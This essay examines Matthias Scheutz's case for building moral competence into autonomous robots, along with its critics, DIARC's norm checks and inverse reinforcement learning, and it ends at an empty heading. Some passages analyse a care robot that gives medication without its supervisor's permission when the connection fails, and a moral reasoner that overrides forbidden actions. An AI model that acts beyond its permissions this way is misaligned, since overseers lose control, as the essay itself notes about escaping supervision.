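# Matthias Scheutz's case for moral competence in autonomous agents

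## Scheutz's chapter and its background in machine ethics

*The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* (2016), by Matthias Scheutz, is a book chapter about robots that make some decisions without a human operator. Scheutz is a professor of computer science at Tufts University in Massachusetts and directs its Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory. He holds that autonomous robots will harm people in situations their designers did not foresee, even with standard safety precautions. He thinks a ban is unrealistic, and that without one, the only way to minimise the harm is to give robots explicit moral norms and the ability to reason with them.

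A norm in this sense is a community's standard for what one must, may or must not do in a given kind of situation. Scheutz wants norms inside the robot's control architecture, the organisation of the programs it uses to perceive, decide and act. He thinks adding a few rules to an existing decision program would not be enough.

Scheutz calls the chapter a plea, and much of its last part is a research agenda. The chapter contains no finished moral reasoner and no new experiment. He concedes that it is still unclear what human moral competence consists of, let alone how to reproduce it in a machine. He argues that roboticists should start anyway, in parallel with psychologists, because increasingly complex robots will go into use in the meantime. The agenda lists nine questions, from how a robot might detect a morally charged situation (one where its action or inaction can harm someone or break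 a moral norm) to whether people will accept moral robots at all. His laboratory had only begun to modify its control architecture, DIARC, to catch forbidden actions and states, and the reference list gives the paper on that work as "in preparation".

### Publication history

Scheutz first presented the chapter as a talk on 22 September 2013 at St Antony's College, Oxford, during the second conference on Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI). In PT-AI's *Programme* (2013), the talk opens a session on "Morals" and has the same title as the chapter. The abstract in the conference booklet already contains the chapter's central claim, that any everyday decision can become morally charged.

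The manuscript dates from 2014. It cites several papers from that year as forthcoming, and a companion paper, *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), by Scheutz and the Brown University psychologist Bertram Malle, cites the chapter as forthcoming. This is probably why a Tufts University project page still dates the chapter to 2014. The copy on the laboratory's website is a draft, and its third section opens with a leftover reminder to stress that a machine must first recognise a morally charged situation. A few paragraphs later, Scheutz sets this problem of perception aside to concentrate on decisions.

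Springer published the chapter in 2016 in *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, a volume of selected and invited papers edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller, who had organised the conference. The chapter fills pages 517 to 527 of volume 376 in the Synthese Library series, according to *2nd PT-AI 2013*, a contents list in the computer-science bibliography dblp. (PT-AI's own page gives the volume as 377, but Springer also gives 376.) The first paper after Müller's introduction, on rationality and intelligence, is by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who became a leading advocate of value alignment, the aim of making an AI system's behaviour accord with human values. Scheutz's group later disputed the idea that machines could achieve this by learning rewards from human behaviour.

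### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically or reason about ethics. The name dates from a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. In 2005 researchers met for the first time to discuss how to build such machines, and the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on the subject the following year. In that issue James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted machines into four kinds according to their ethical status, and Scheutz uses this scheme. The examples below come from Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), which he wrote for a more general audience.

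- Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations in their design, usually to do with safety or security, but do not reason about them. Aircraft carry devices that warn the pilot when the ground is near.
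- Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information, use it to decide what to do, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. For an example Moor had to turn to fiction, to Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
- Full ethical agents can do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

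Scheutz's argument depends on the difference between implicit and explicit agents. He counts a coffeemaker as an impact agent because its coffee may be welcome or scald someone. Robots already on the market count as implicit agents because their makers built in obstacle avoidance and similar precautions. Those precautions work in the cases the designers thought of, and Scheutz wants explicit agents to handle the others.

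Moor had also recommended aiming for explicit ethical agents, because he considered full ethical agency too ambitious and implicit agency not ambitious enough. He was more guarded about the prospects, though, and warned in 2006 that explicit agents would be extremely difficult to build without a better understanding of ethics, machine learning and cognition. In 2009 he thought the most serious objection was that computers lack common sense and cope badly with open, unpredictable environments, so explicit agents might do well enough only in a limited set of situations, such as disaster relief. Scheutz argues that robots need explicit ethics because the world is open in this way. The two positions are compatible but in tension, since robots would most need explicit ethics in the environments where Moor expected them to perform worst.

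The scheme is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, asks whether the four categories have any value for regulators now that the European Union has its AI Act.

### Earlier proposals

Scheutz presents the chapter as following earlier appeals for moral machines, "albeit for different reasons". He names two at the start, one of which is *Moral Machines* (2009), by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen. Allen explained in a 2010 publication of the Austrian Ministry of Defence that a chief goal of the book was to start a discussion about whether a machine with only some of the capacities for moral decision-making would be better than one with no ethical sensitivity at all. Those capacities could be top-down (from stated principles) or bottom-up (from experience).

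The other is the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, described a prototype that uses a computational stand-in for guilt to change what a robot is doing. Their examples came from the battlefield, but they believed the method would also work in other settings, including care of the elderly.

The chapter presents two further projects as research already under way. In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should perform an action only if there is a proof that the action is permissible. The proof must be valid in a human-selected deontic logic, a formal system for reasoning about obligation and permission. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson's MedEthEx, also from 2006, was a prototype adviser on medical ethics. It left the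 decision to a person, so it was more modest than the robots Scheutz has in mind.

Scheutz does not set out his predecessors' motives one by one, but his reasons clearly differ from Arkin's. In *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (2014), the *Defense One* journalist Patrick Tucker quotes a 2007 paper in which Arkin said he was convinced that unmanned systems could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers can. Arkin's case for moral robots in war rests on the failings of soldiers, whereas Scheutz starts from the failings of robots, and is concerned with homes, roads and warehouses as much as battlefields.

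Scheutz is closer to Wallach, who told Tucker that robots were entering more and more settings where nobody could predict what they would meet, and that they would therefore need some kind of ethical reasoning. Wallach called this "functional morality", as opposed to the "operational morality" of a machine whose operator can foresee every situation and program a response to it. The first half of Scheutz's argument is very similar, and people in machine ethics already agreed by 2014 that robots would meet unforeseen situations. Scheutz added that almost any everyday decision can become a moral dilemma, so a robot can face one without going to war or entering any other extreme setting.

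### The components of moral competence

The chapter says little about what moral competence consists of. Scheutz gave a rough definition in *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014), a Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute press release about the project that funded much of this work. By this definition, a morally competent agent can learn, discuss and apply, in both its reasoning and its actions, the laws and conventions "on which humans tend to agree". The last clause is a little surprising, since the chapter relies heavily on dilemmas about which, as Scheutz stresses, people often disagree.

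Scheutz developed a fuller answer with Malle. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014), they took human abilities as the model and divided them into four components. Their companion paper, by Scheutz and Malle, covers much of the same material from the engineering side, and together the two papers give a fair idea of what each component would require.

- A system of norms, with the language and concepts to communicate about them. The robot needs notions such as "permissible", "obligatory" and "forbidden", and some knowledge of what it means to violate a norm and what sanctions typically follow.
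- Moral cognition and affect. This takes in noticing that someone is violating a norm and working out who is to blame and how much. It also takes in emotions such as empathy and resentment, which a robot would have to model at least well enough to predict how people will react.
- Moral decision making and action. Norms have to constrain the robot's plans. Its representations of actions must also separate means, ends and side effects, because intending harm differs morally from knowingly causing it as an unavoidable by-product of something legitimate.
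- Moral communication. The robot has to understand instructions in moral language, recognise when people are blaming it, and explain or justify what it did in terms they can accept.

In an interview with Brown University, Malle warned against looking for a single "moral module" in the brain or in a robot. He expected a distributed network of processes for perception, norms, learning, decision and communication. If he is right, this supports Scheutz's demand that moral capacities be built deep into the architecture, but also makes the engineering task much larger.

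Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, made moral vocabulary a separate element of moral competence, bringing the total to five. They also suggested that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and open to blame, if they perceive it to have norms, a moral vocabulary and at least one of the other three elements. This hypothesis is about how people perceive robots, so a robot could meet the condition and still make bad decisions.

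In *Learning How to Behave*, a later handbook chapter, Malle and Scheutz kept five elements but arranged them as two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities (judgment, action and communication). They added that nobody could program the whole network of human norms in advance, so robots would need algorithms to acquire and update the norms of the place where they work. They wrote that existing robots had "at best rudimentary moral competence".

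### The Navy-funded project

The US Department of Defense funded this programme. In 2014 its Office of Naval Research gave a Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative award to a project named "Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots". Tucker put the sum at $7.5 million over five years. Scheutz was principal investigator, with Malle at Brown and the logician Selmer Bringsjord at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute as co-investigators. Rensselaer also named two consultants, John Mikhail of Georgetown and Joshua Knobe of Yale.

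Scheutz had presented the chapter's thesis in Oxford the autumn before the award, so the award cannot have prompted it. Tufts University lists the chapter among the project's publications, but the list also includes papers from 2011 and 2012, so being listed does not prove that the Navy paid for the work. Scheutz and Malle do acknowledge the grant in their companion paper.

The three laboratories divided the work. Malle's group would study how moral competence operates in people and later test prototypes on them, asking, for instance, whether they would put a loved one in the robot's care. The computational side would use DIARC as its framework. Bringsjord's group would supply the logic. Every decision would go through a very fast ethical check, which would trigger slower, more deliberate reasoning if needed. Tufts University describes a hierarchy of such systems, whose fastest level only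 flags ethically charged situations. The approach was inspired by the software behind Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. Detecting ethically charged situations is also the first item on Scheutz's list of nine questions.

Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute illustrated the aim with a robot medic that comes upon a Marine with a fractured thighbone while taking urgently needed medicine to a field hospital. The robot has to decide whether it should stop and, if the bleeding could kill him without traction, whether it may apply traction despite the extreme pain this would cause.

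Paul Bello, who directed the cognitive science programme at the Office of Naval Research, gave Tucker the Navy's reasons. Automation was advancing quickly, and self-driving cars were already legal in several states while researchers were still catching up on the ethics. The Navy did not want to be similarly behind on the ethics where lives were at stake. Even an unarmed robot might have to choose whom to evacuate or treat first. Bello was thinking mainly of rescue and medicine but would not rule out robots in combat zones.

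That last possibility troubled Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons. He accepted the wounded-soldier case as a good simple example but feared that the same system would be extended to machines that decide whom to kill. He also told Tucker that the project would not produce a moral robot, because morality requires understanding others and what it is to suffer, and a robot with rules of ethics "won't really care". In Moor's terms, Sharkey is objecting to calling such a machine a full ethical agent, which neither Moor nor Scheutz proposed to build. Sharkey's other remark, that the robot will follow "a human designer's idea of ethics", is harder for Scheutz to answer, because an explicit agent has to get its norms from somewhere and Scheutz does not say in the chapter whose they should be.

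## The argument from unforeseen situations and moral dilemmas, and its critics

Scheutz starts from the premise that the world is open. Robots encounter objects and events their designers could not have anticipated, and people use robots in ways nobody imagined. An autonomous robot will therefore eventually make what Scheutz calls an "inadequate" decision, which can be anything from a slightly inefficient choice to a grave moral violation. He does not think machine learning helps. A robot that keeps learning while in use may cope with more situations, but its designers have even less control over what it does.

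Scheutz gives three everyday examples involving existing robots, which he made up but considers likely. A cat jumps onto a stationary vacuum robot, the robot starts up quickly, and the cat leaps off in fright and sprains its ankle. A warehouse robot senses a worker about to dash past and stops suddenly to avoid a collision, but the stop causes the worker to run into it and get hurt. A doll cries so realistically that the toddler playing with it starts crying too. None of the robots can tell that it has hurt anyone, so none can learn to avoid doing it again.

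The examples show how precautions can fail in situations the designers did not foresee, but it is less clear that moral reasoning would have helped. The vacuum robot does not detect the cat on top of it or predict that moving off suddenly will frighten the cat. A norm against hurting animals would make no difference until the robot could do both, and then a simple safety rule about starting slowly would probably be enough. Scheutz's example of a military transport vehicle supports his case better. The vehicle is carrying wounded people when missing soldiers call it from behind enemy lines, and it decides not to go back for them. Even if it perceived everything correctly, it still had to weigh one group's safety against the other's.

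### Repairs to the decision rule

Scheutz next imagines a robot with the rule "in situation S, do action A", where A is morally wrong in S. He tries one repair after another.

1. Forbid listed actions. The robot checks A against a list of impermissible actions and refrains if it finds A there. It may then do nothing at all, and in some situations doing nothing is also wrong.
2. Choose the best permitted action. The designers add inaction to the list where necessary, and the robot picks the option it rates highest among those not on the list. This fails when every option is on the list. The rule then gives no result, so the robot stands still, which the rule forbids.
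3. If nothing is permitted, take the option with the highest utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, but the robot's numbers may leave out moral value, so the top-scoring option need not be the least harmful. Scheutz adds that some rights may "trump" utility, an idea he takes from Ronald Dworkin. On this view killing a person is never acceptable, whatever it scores.
4. Add moral values to the utility function. The robot may not know how much harm to expect, and finding out can be dangerous in itself. The transport vehicle, for instance, would put its wounded passengers at risk by making a detour to see how strong the enemy is. The calculation may also take too long, and designers cannot do it in advance for situations they have not foreseen.

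Scheutz is right that the first two repairs leave gaps and that the third relies on ordinary utility, which does not match moral value. His appeal to rights helps his case less, because the third repair is for situations in which every option is forbidden. If every option violates a right, an absolute ban on violating rights leaves the robot with no permitted option, as it was after the second repair. Scheutz shows that the fourth repair is difficult, but not that it cannot work.

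### The wounded person

Scheutz also objects to adding moral values because it is unclear how to combine them with ordinary costs. For example, a robot that finds a severely wounded person can either carry the person to hospital or call for help and wait. With one set of costs it carries the person, but with another that differs only in non-moral costs such as energy, it calls for help because the cost of carrying is too high. Scheutz finds it intuitive that no energy cost should stop the robot from helping directly.

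He gives no figures, so the ones below are invented. Carrying has a moral value of 10, calling for help has a moral value of 6, and only carrying uses energy.

| Invented case | Carry | Call for help | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy cost 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 6 | Carry |
| Energy cost 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 | Call for help |
| Energy cost 5, moral values multiplied by 10 | 100 − 5 = 95 | 60 | Carry |

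The higher energy cost reverses the robot's choice, as Scheutz feared, but giving the moral values more weight restores the original choice. The robot carries the person whenever four times that weight exceeds the energy cost. The choice therefore depends on the weights, but this does not prove that utilities must fail.

Scheutz could answer that a large enough energy use will outweigh moral values at any fixed weight. With a weight of 10, an energy use of 41 makes the robot call for help again, by 60 to 59. A designer who wants energy never to outweigh moral values can have the robot compare moral values first and use energy only to break ties. That may not be the right design, though, since a robot whose battery would run out halfway to the hospital ought to call for help. The remaining part of the objection is Scheutz's suggestion that the right way to combine the two kinds of value may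 change from one situation to another, which he leaves as an open question.

### The care robot's dilemma

Scheutz thinks moral dilemmas would remain even if engineers solved all these problems. He uses the term loosely for situations in which moral requirements conflict, and people often disagree about what to do in them.

In his main example, a robot looks after a largely immobile person at home. It has to keep the patient's pain as low as possible and consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows the drug would be harmless, but it cannot reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down. It can either give the drug without permission or let the patient suffer.

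Scheutz and Malle set out the dilemma in deontic logic, where OA means that A is obligatory, ◇A that A is physically possible, and ¬A that A is not the case. An agent faces a dilemma when OA and OB both hold but ¬◇(A ∧ B), so that it ought to do each of two things and cannot do both. In a shortened notation, with P for having permission and G for giving the drug, the care robot's case runs as follows:

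- ¬P → O¬G. Without permission, the robot must not give the drug.
- Pain → OG. If the patient is in pain, the robot must give it.
- ¬P and Pain. The robot has no permission, and the patient is in pain.
- Therefore O¬G and OG, and the robot cannot both give the drug and not give it.

These obligations conflict, but they are not yet a logical contradiction. A contradiction follows if the robot also accepts Kant's principle that "ought implies can" (OA → ◇A). The robot infers O(A ∧ B) from OA and OB, and the principle then yields ◇(A ∧ B), which is false in a dilemma because the robot cannot do both.

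Scheutz and Malle suggest that the same principle might resolve the robot's dilemma. The robot is supposed to obtain permission, but since it cannot, it has no duty to do so. They conclude that it can then also drop the ban on giving the drug without permission. It would record this reasoning and use it to justify itself to the supervisor.

Cancelling the duty to obtain permission does not seem to lift the ban. "Ought implies can" cancels only duties that the robot is unable to carry out. The robot cannot obtain permission, but it can easily obey the ban by refraining. The duty to obtain permission is also absent from the formal version of the dilemma, so cancelling it leaves the conflict unchanged. The principle does imply that the robot cannot be bound by both remaining duties at once, but it does not determine which one should be dropped. To decide, the robot needs a further premise, for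 instance that the ban exists only to make it consult the supervisor when it can. This may be right for a harmless painkiller, but it would be risky as a general policy, because the robot would escape supervision whenever its connection failed.

Scheutz and Malle concede that writing norms down does not settle what a robot should do. They describe a robot that has a duty to harm nobody and a duty to obey a certain person. That person orders it to do something that will necessarily hurt someone, but disobeying will hurt the person who gave the order. By a widely accepted principle, if an action is obligatory, then so is whatever it necessarily brings about, so the robot must do harm and must not do harm. Explicit norms alone therefore leave the robot no more able to decide than the second repair did.

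An agent would need to rank the conflicting norms, and ranking is similar to weighting. This blurs the contrast Scheutz draws in the chapter, where he writes that simple rule-based or utility-theoretic approaches are "doomed to fail" in dilemmas. He looks instead to what a human carer would do, which would probably depend on how bad the pain is and on the carer's empathy, willingness to ignore strict orders, and ability to justify the violation afterwards.

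### How common dilemmas are, and what a robot would have to know

Scheutz and Malle write that "probably the strongest case" for building moral decision-making into robots is that any ordinary decision can turn into a dilemma. They argue that any decision involving several agents becomes a dilemma if the consequences of the available actions are changed so that each action harms someone and spares someone else.

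This works, but changing the costs changes the situation. The argument shows that dilemmas are possible anywhere, but not how often robots will meet them, and neither paper gives any figures. The rate matters because a moral reasoner would cost money to build and would make mistakes, some of them in situations that a plain safeguard would have handled. Rarity alone would not defeat Scheutz's argument, however, because if each robot met a dilemma once in a million hours of operation, a fleet of a million robots would meet about one every hour.

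Scheutz also argues that a robot relying on utilities will not have the numbers it needs in time. In his example, a boy chasing a ball runs into the road in front of a self-driving car. Braking will not be enough, and the only alternative is to swerve into a parked car with a person inside. The self-driving car cannot work out appropriate values for everyone's costs and benefits before it has to act.

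Missing information also hampers reasoning from norms. The self-driving car has to find out whether anyone is in the parked car, whichever way it reasons. The care robot could derive its two conflicting duties only because it knew that the patient was in pain and that it had no permission. Norms do spare a robot from putting a number on every outcome, but that advantage is too small for Scheutz to rule out utilities altogether.

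### The nine research questions

Scheutz does not claim to have solved these problems for robots that reason from norms. He ends with nine questions for roboticists, which fall into four groups:

- Detection. How can a robot detect a morally charged context or a dilemma? How can it detect that a set of actions is not permissible? How can it detect that all of its possible actions are impermissible?
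- Representation. How should designers define and use representations for moral reasoning? How can they incorporate moral values into utility calculations?
- Choice. How should a robot choose the best of several impermissible actions? How can it cope with the computation and knowledge that an informed moral decision requires? How can it reach an ethically sound decision within a time limit?
- Acceptance. How can researchers determine whether people will accept moral robots?

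The question about utility calculations suggests that Scheutz had not given up on the fourth repair, despite the phrase "doomed to fail". The questions about knowledge and time are the same difficulties he raised against utilities, applied here to any robot that makes moral decisions.

### The dispute over artificial moral agents

Scheutz restated his case in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017), an article for *AI Magazine*. He wrote that morality runs through every level of society, from etiquette to law, so robots that work among people will risk causing harm unless they meet people's normative expectations. He called for moral competence in all cognitive systems meant for human social settings, and wrote that no existing cognitive architecture had even a rudimentary form of it. This version of his case depends less on dilemmas, because a robot in a home or a shop would encounter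 ordinary norms all the time. *An AI Ethics Course Highlighting Explicit Ethical Agents*, which describes a course taught during the pandemic, cites the article for the older point about unforeseen situations and includes a robot lifeguard and a robot bartender among its examples.

Two months after the restatement, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, rejected six reasons machine ethicists gave for building robots with moral reasoning. They defined an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally, without real-time human input, about matters beyond safety and security. They called for a moratorium on selling such robots.

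Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, which collects separate answers from eight contributors, who often disagree with one another. Formosa and Ryan also replied, in *Making Moral Machines*, defending artificial moral agents for some purposes and contexts. Sison and Redín (2021) then sided with the critics in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*.

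Only van Wynsberghe and Robbins discuss Scheutz's own words, quoting his chapter twice. Formosa and Ryan cite him only on the danger of unhealthy attachments to robots, Sison and Redín list him among those whose views they reject, and Poulsen and colleagues do not mention him. None of the four papers discusses the care robot's dilemma or his repairs to the decision rule, so the dispute is more about his conclusion than his detailed argument.

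#### Whether moral robots are inevitable

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that Scheutz does not specify what counts as harm or how autonomous a robot must be before it needs moral reasoning. They argue that if the misuse of personal data is a harm, then televisions, fridges and kettles need moral reasoning too, which is untenable. This objection is not quite fair, since Scheutz is writing about machines that choose between actions and does not propose that a coffeemaker should reason about ethics. It is stronger against his vacuum robot, for which a moral reasoner does seem excessive.

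They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home can hurt someone, but nobody expects it to reason ethically. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, is used in life-and-death situations, but a human operator makes the decision.

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs no morals, but they hold that some machines do. Their standard example is a self-driving car that has to act before any human could take over. Fabio Fossa, a contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, points out that Corti is not autonomous and so proves little. He argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, automating the whole task also hands over a moral role. Another contributor, Alan Winfield, who has built experimental ethical robots, agrees with the critics that explicit moral agents are not inevitable.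 In 2019 he knew of only a handful of laboratory prototypes, so he considered a call to halt commercial development premature.

Sison and Redín reply to Formosa and Ryan that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons leave people out of the decision only because people choose to release them, and that laws could forbid their release. They are right that nothing forces this choice. But Scheutz makes the conditional claim that autonomous robots will need moral competence if they go into general use. He does call a ban unrealistic, but he gives no evidence for this prediction about what people will do.

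#### Whether safe machines are enough

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also quote Scheutz's claim that morally competent robots are "the only way to minimize human harm". In his manuscript he adds "short of prohibiting the deployment of autonomous robots", which their quotation omits. They reply that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines in other ways. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people do not normally use chainsaws in daycare centres. They argue that preventing harm is a matter of safety, and that calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe it cares about them.

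Formosa and Ryan consider this a false choice. They describe three kinds of case in which a safe robot is not enough:

- Inaction allows harm. A merely safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not pull anyone out either.
- One person's safety conflicts with another's, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medication.

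They add that a robot needs moral reasoning in such cases only if leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. Scheutz's care robot seems to meet this condition, because the person who should decide is out of reach. Sison and Redín answer that a safety rule could prohibit standing between the robot and the river, and that designers could build a separate rescue robot. They argue that the robot faces the other two kinds of conflict only if people allow it to decide alone. A safety rule and a rescue robot may be enough for a known river, but they help less with the unforeseen hazards that worry Scheutz.

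Adam Poulsen proposes combining the two approaches. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, out of respect for the user's independence, and takes them back when a collision is imminent. Safety always overrides the ethical decision. This priority is sensible for a wheelchair, but it gives no guidance when every option endangers someone.

#### Limiting what robots are used for

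Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also suggest that designers can deal with unpredictable machines by restricting where they operate, and this is their most damaging point against Scheutz. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, but this harms no one because the program only plays Go. Scheutz considers prohibiting autonomous robots and making them morally competent, but he overlooks the many options in between, such as a fence between robots and people, which would have protected the warehouse worker in his example.

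Formosa and Ryan reply that some robots are useful only in places nobody can close off. Robbins has since proposed "envelopment", which for self-driving cars would mean special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave people outside the zones exposed to more dangerous human drivers, and that a person or an animal could still enter the zones.

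The contributors to Poulsen and colleagues' paper also disagree on this. Alejandro Rosas thinks that robots with a limited field of work can follow rules fixed in advance. He rejects Formosa and Ryan's main example, self-driving cars, because he thinks their behaviour in a crash should simply comply with the law. He thinks robots will need explicit moral reasoning only when they can learn about any subject and move about freely. Winfield accepts that the real world makes all robots more or less unpredictable, which is close to Scheutz's premise, but denies that this is a special reason to build moral agents.

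Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built the medical adviser MedEthEx, want machines to act on ethical principles, but would not let them act autonomously where there is no consensus about the right behaviour. Scheutz wants robots to have moral competence for dilemmas in which people disagree, so the Andersons would keep robots out of some of the situations that most concern him. Their rule might still allow his care robot, if most people agreed that it should give a harmless painkiller. It would probably exclude a self-driving car that has to choose between the boy in the road and the person in the parked car.

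## Programs that follow explicit norms, compared with learning values from behaviour

Scheutz's laboratory had started building norms into a robot before any of these critics wrote. In their companion paper, Scheutz and Malle describe two changes to DIARC's Action Manager, the component that carries out action scripts (sequences of actions that achieve a goal).

### Norm checks in DIARC

The first change gives each script a set of forbidden actions, which can vary with the context. The Action Manager then goes through the script one action at a time:

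1. It checks whether the action is in the forbidden set. If not, the robot performs it.
2. If the action is forbidden, the Action Manager looks for a permitted alternative, and may ask the task planner for a whole new plan.
3. If it finds no alternative, it asks a moral reasoner (if the robot has one) whether to override the ban, for instance because leaving the action undone would be morally worse.
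4. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, the robot performs the action, which stays in the forbidden set for the future. Otherwise the script fails.

This is better than the second repair in the chapter, which gave no result when every option was forbidden. But the moral reasoner has to make all the difficult decisions, and Scheutz and Malle do not say how. In the care robot's dilemma, for example, the outcome depends on step 3. Without a moral reasoner, the robot would let the script fail, and the patient would stay in pain.

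The second change lets a script include a goal state and a set of forbidden states. People often find it easier to rule out a state, such as a dehydrated patient, than to list every action that could lead to it. Checking whether the goal is in the forbidden set is easy, but the goal may imply a forbidden state it does not mention. Suppose the robot must never leave the patient alone, and a script would bring both the robot and the nurse to the kitchen. The patient will then be alone if nobody else is in the house.

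To find out whether a goal implies a forbidden state, the robot has to reason from the goal and the other facts it has. If it does, a proof exists and a thorough search will eventually find it, but if it does not, the search may never end. The robot therefore needs a time limit, and any limit risks missing a proof that takes longer to find. Scheutz and Malle wrote that it was not clear how best to set one, and called all of this a first step.

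Two years later, in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) proposed a different check for DIARC that compares the robot's plan with situations in its memory. In their example, a kitchen robot has to bring someone a knife. The program scores the plan's similarity to three scenes: an attack from behind with a baseball bat (0.4465), a surprise bouquet of flowers (0.4285), and a person with a hot saucepan who warns others while passing behind them (0.2910). The attack is the closest match, so the robot changes its plan. Once the plan includes a warning, the saucepan scene becomes the closest match and the robot goes ahead. The outcome is sensible, but if the bouquet had scored 0.02 higher, the robot would have come up behind the person with a knife and no warning.

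### Inverse reinforcement learning

These programs need someone to supply the norms or the scenes. Value alignment, a term Scheutz does not use in the chapter, is often associated with the opposite approach, in which the machine infers what people want by observing what they do. In 2016 Stuart Russell and two colleagues suggested using inverse reinforcement learning for this.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Researchers usually model its world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) for that transition. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations of behaviour to look for a reward function that would make that behaviour close to optimal.

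The model has the Markov property, which means the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The reward also depends only on the latest step. As a result, there is always a best policy that chooses each action based only on the current state.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that inverse reinforcement learning is not enough to make a machine ethical. One of their objections is that an agent can learn bad behaviour from bad examples. They imagine an agent in a shop that sells a trinket for $30, which the agent values at $60. The penalty for getting caught stealing is 100. Buying the trinket gains the agent 30, while stealing it gains 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing is the better choice whenever that chance is below about 30%. A second agent that learned from the first would learn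 to steal. Arnold and colleagues admit that this is a problem for any method of learning morality by observation, including their own. They think it is worse for inverse reinforcement learning because people cannot easily inspect what the agent has learned and correct it, for instance by talking to it.

They also object that behaviour does not reveal reasons. One carer may respond to a patient in pain by calling a nurse and another by holding the patient's hand, yet both fulfil the same norm. A machine that only copied these behaviours might learn what to do but not why, so it could not justify its actions or say what it would have done in other circumstances. This is a good objection if the machine has to answer for its actions, but it does not show that the machine would act wrongly.

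### A norm that needs memory

The third objection is mathematical. Arnold and colleagues describe a world with three states, in which the agent always passes through the middle state, s1, on its way between s0 and s2. Two norms apply:

- After s0, the agent must go to s1 and then on to s2.
- After s2, the agent must go to s1 and then must not go back to s2, so it has to return to s0.

The correct path is therefore s0, s1, s2, s1, s0, s1, s2 and so on. The right action at s1 depends on which state the agent just came from, and s1 does not include that information. Arnold and colleagues conclude that any policy without memory fails half the time at s1, and that no reward function over these three states can capture the norms.

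The conclusion about reward functions is correct, but "half the time" needs a qualification. That figure holds if one follows the correct path and checks what a fixed policy would choose at each visit to s1. An agent that actually follows a fixed policy does worse. If it always goes from s1 to s2, it keeps returning to s1 from s2, and its choice is wrong on every visit after the first. An agent without memory that goes from s1 to s2 with probability x errs there at a long-run rate of x² + (1 − x)², which is lowest, at one half, when x is 1/2.

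### The consent simulation

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tests the objection on a more realistic norm, that a robot should give care if and only if the patient's last signal was consent. At each step the patient gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise sends no signal. The state records the current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so there are six possible states.

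In each of 500 trials, a planner that followed the norm gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program inferred a reward function from them and acted on it. In every trial it took the wrong action on between 30% and 70% of steps. Kasenberg and colleagues explain that the right action depends on the last signal, and the state does not contain that signal once it has passed.

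This explanation appears to be mistaken, because the state also records whether the robot has just given care. The following policy uses only the current state:

| Signal now | Care at the previous step | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Consent given | Yes or no | Give care |
| Consent withdrawn | Yes or no | Do not give care |
| None | Yes | Give care |
| None | No | Do not give care |

This robot is always right from the first signal onwards. It repeats its last action until a new signal arrives, so its own behaviour preserves the information it needs.

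The more likely cause of the failure is the kind of reward the program could infer. Kasenberg and colleagues treated each of the six states as a feature, which suggests that the program attached rewards to states alone. In this simulation, the next state depends on the robot's action and on chance, but not on the current state. If only states carry rewards, the same action is therefore best in every state, and the robot should either always give care, even just after the patient has refused, or never give it. Such a robot would be wrong about half the time, which fits the results. Rewarding combinations of state and action, such as giving one point for each correct choice in the table, would make the correct policy the best one, and Kasenberg and colleagues' definition of a reward function allows this.

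The three-state example still proves that some norms need memory. The consent simulation adds little to that proof and should not count as evidence that inverse reinforcement learning cannot learn consent.

### Adding the history to the state

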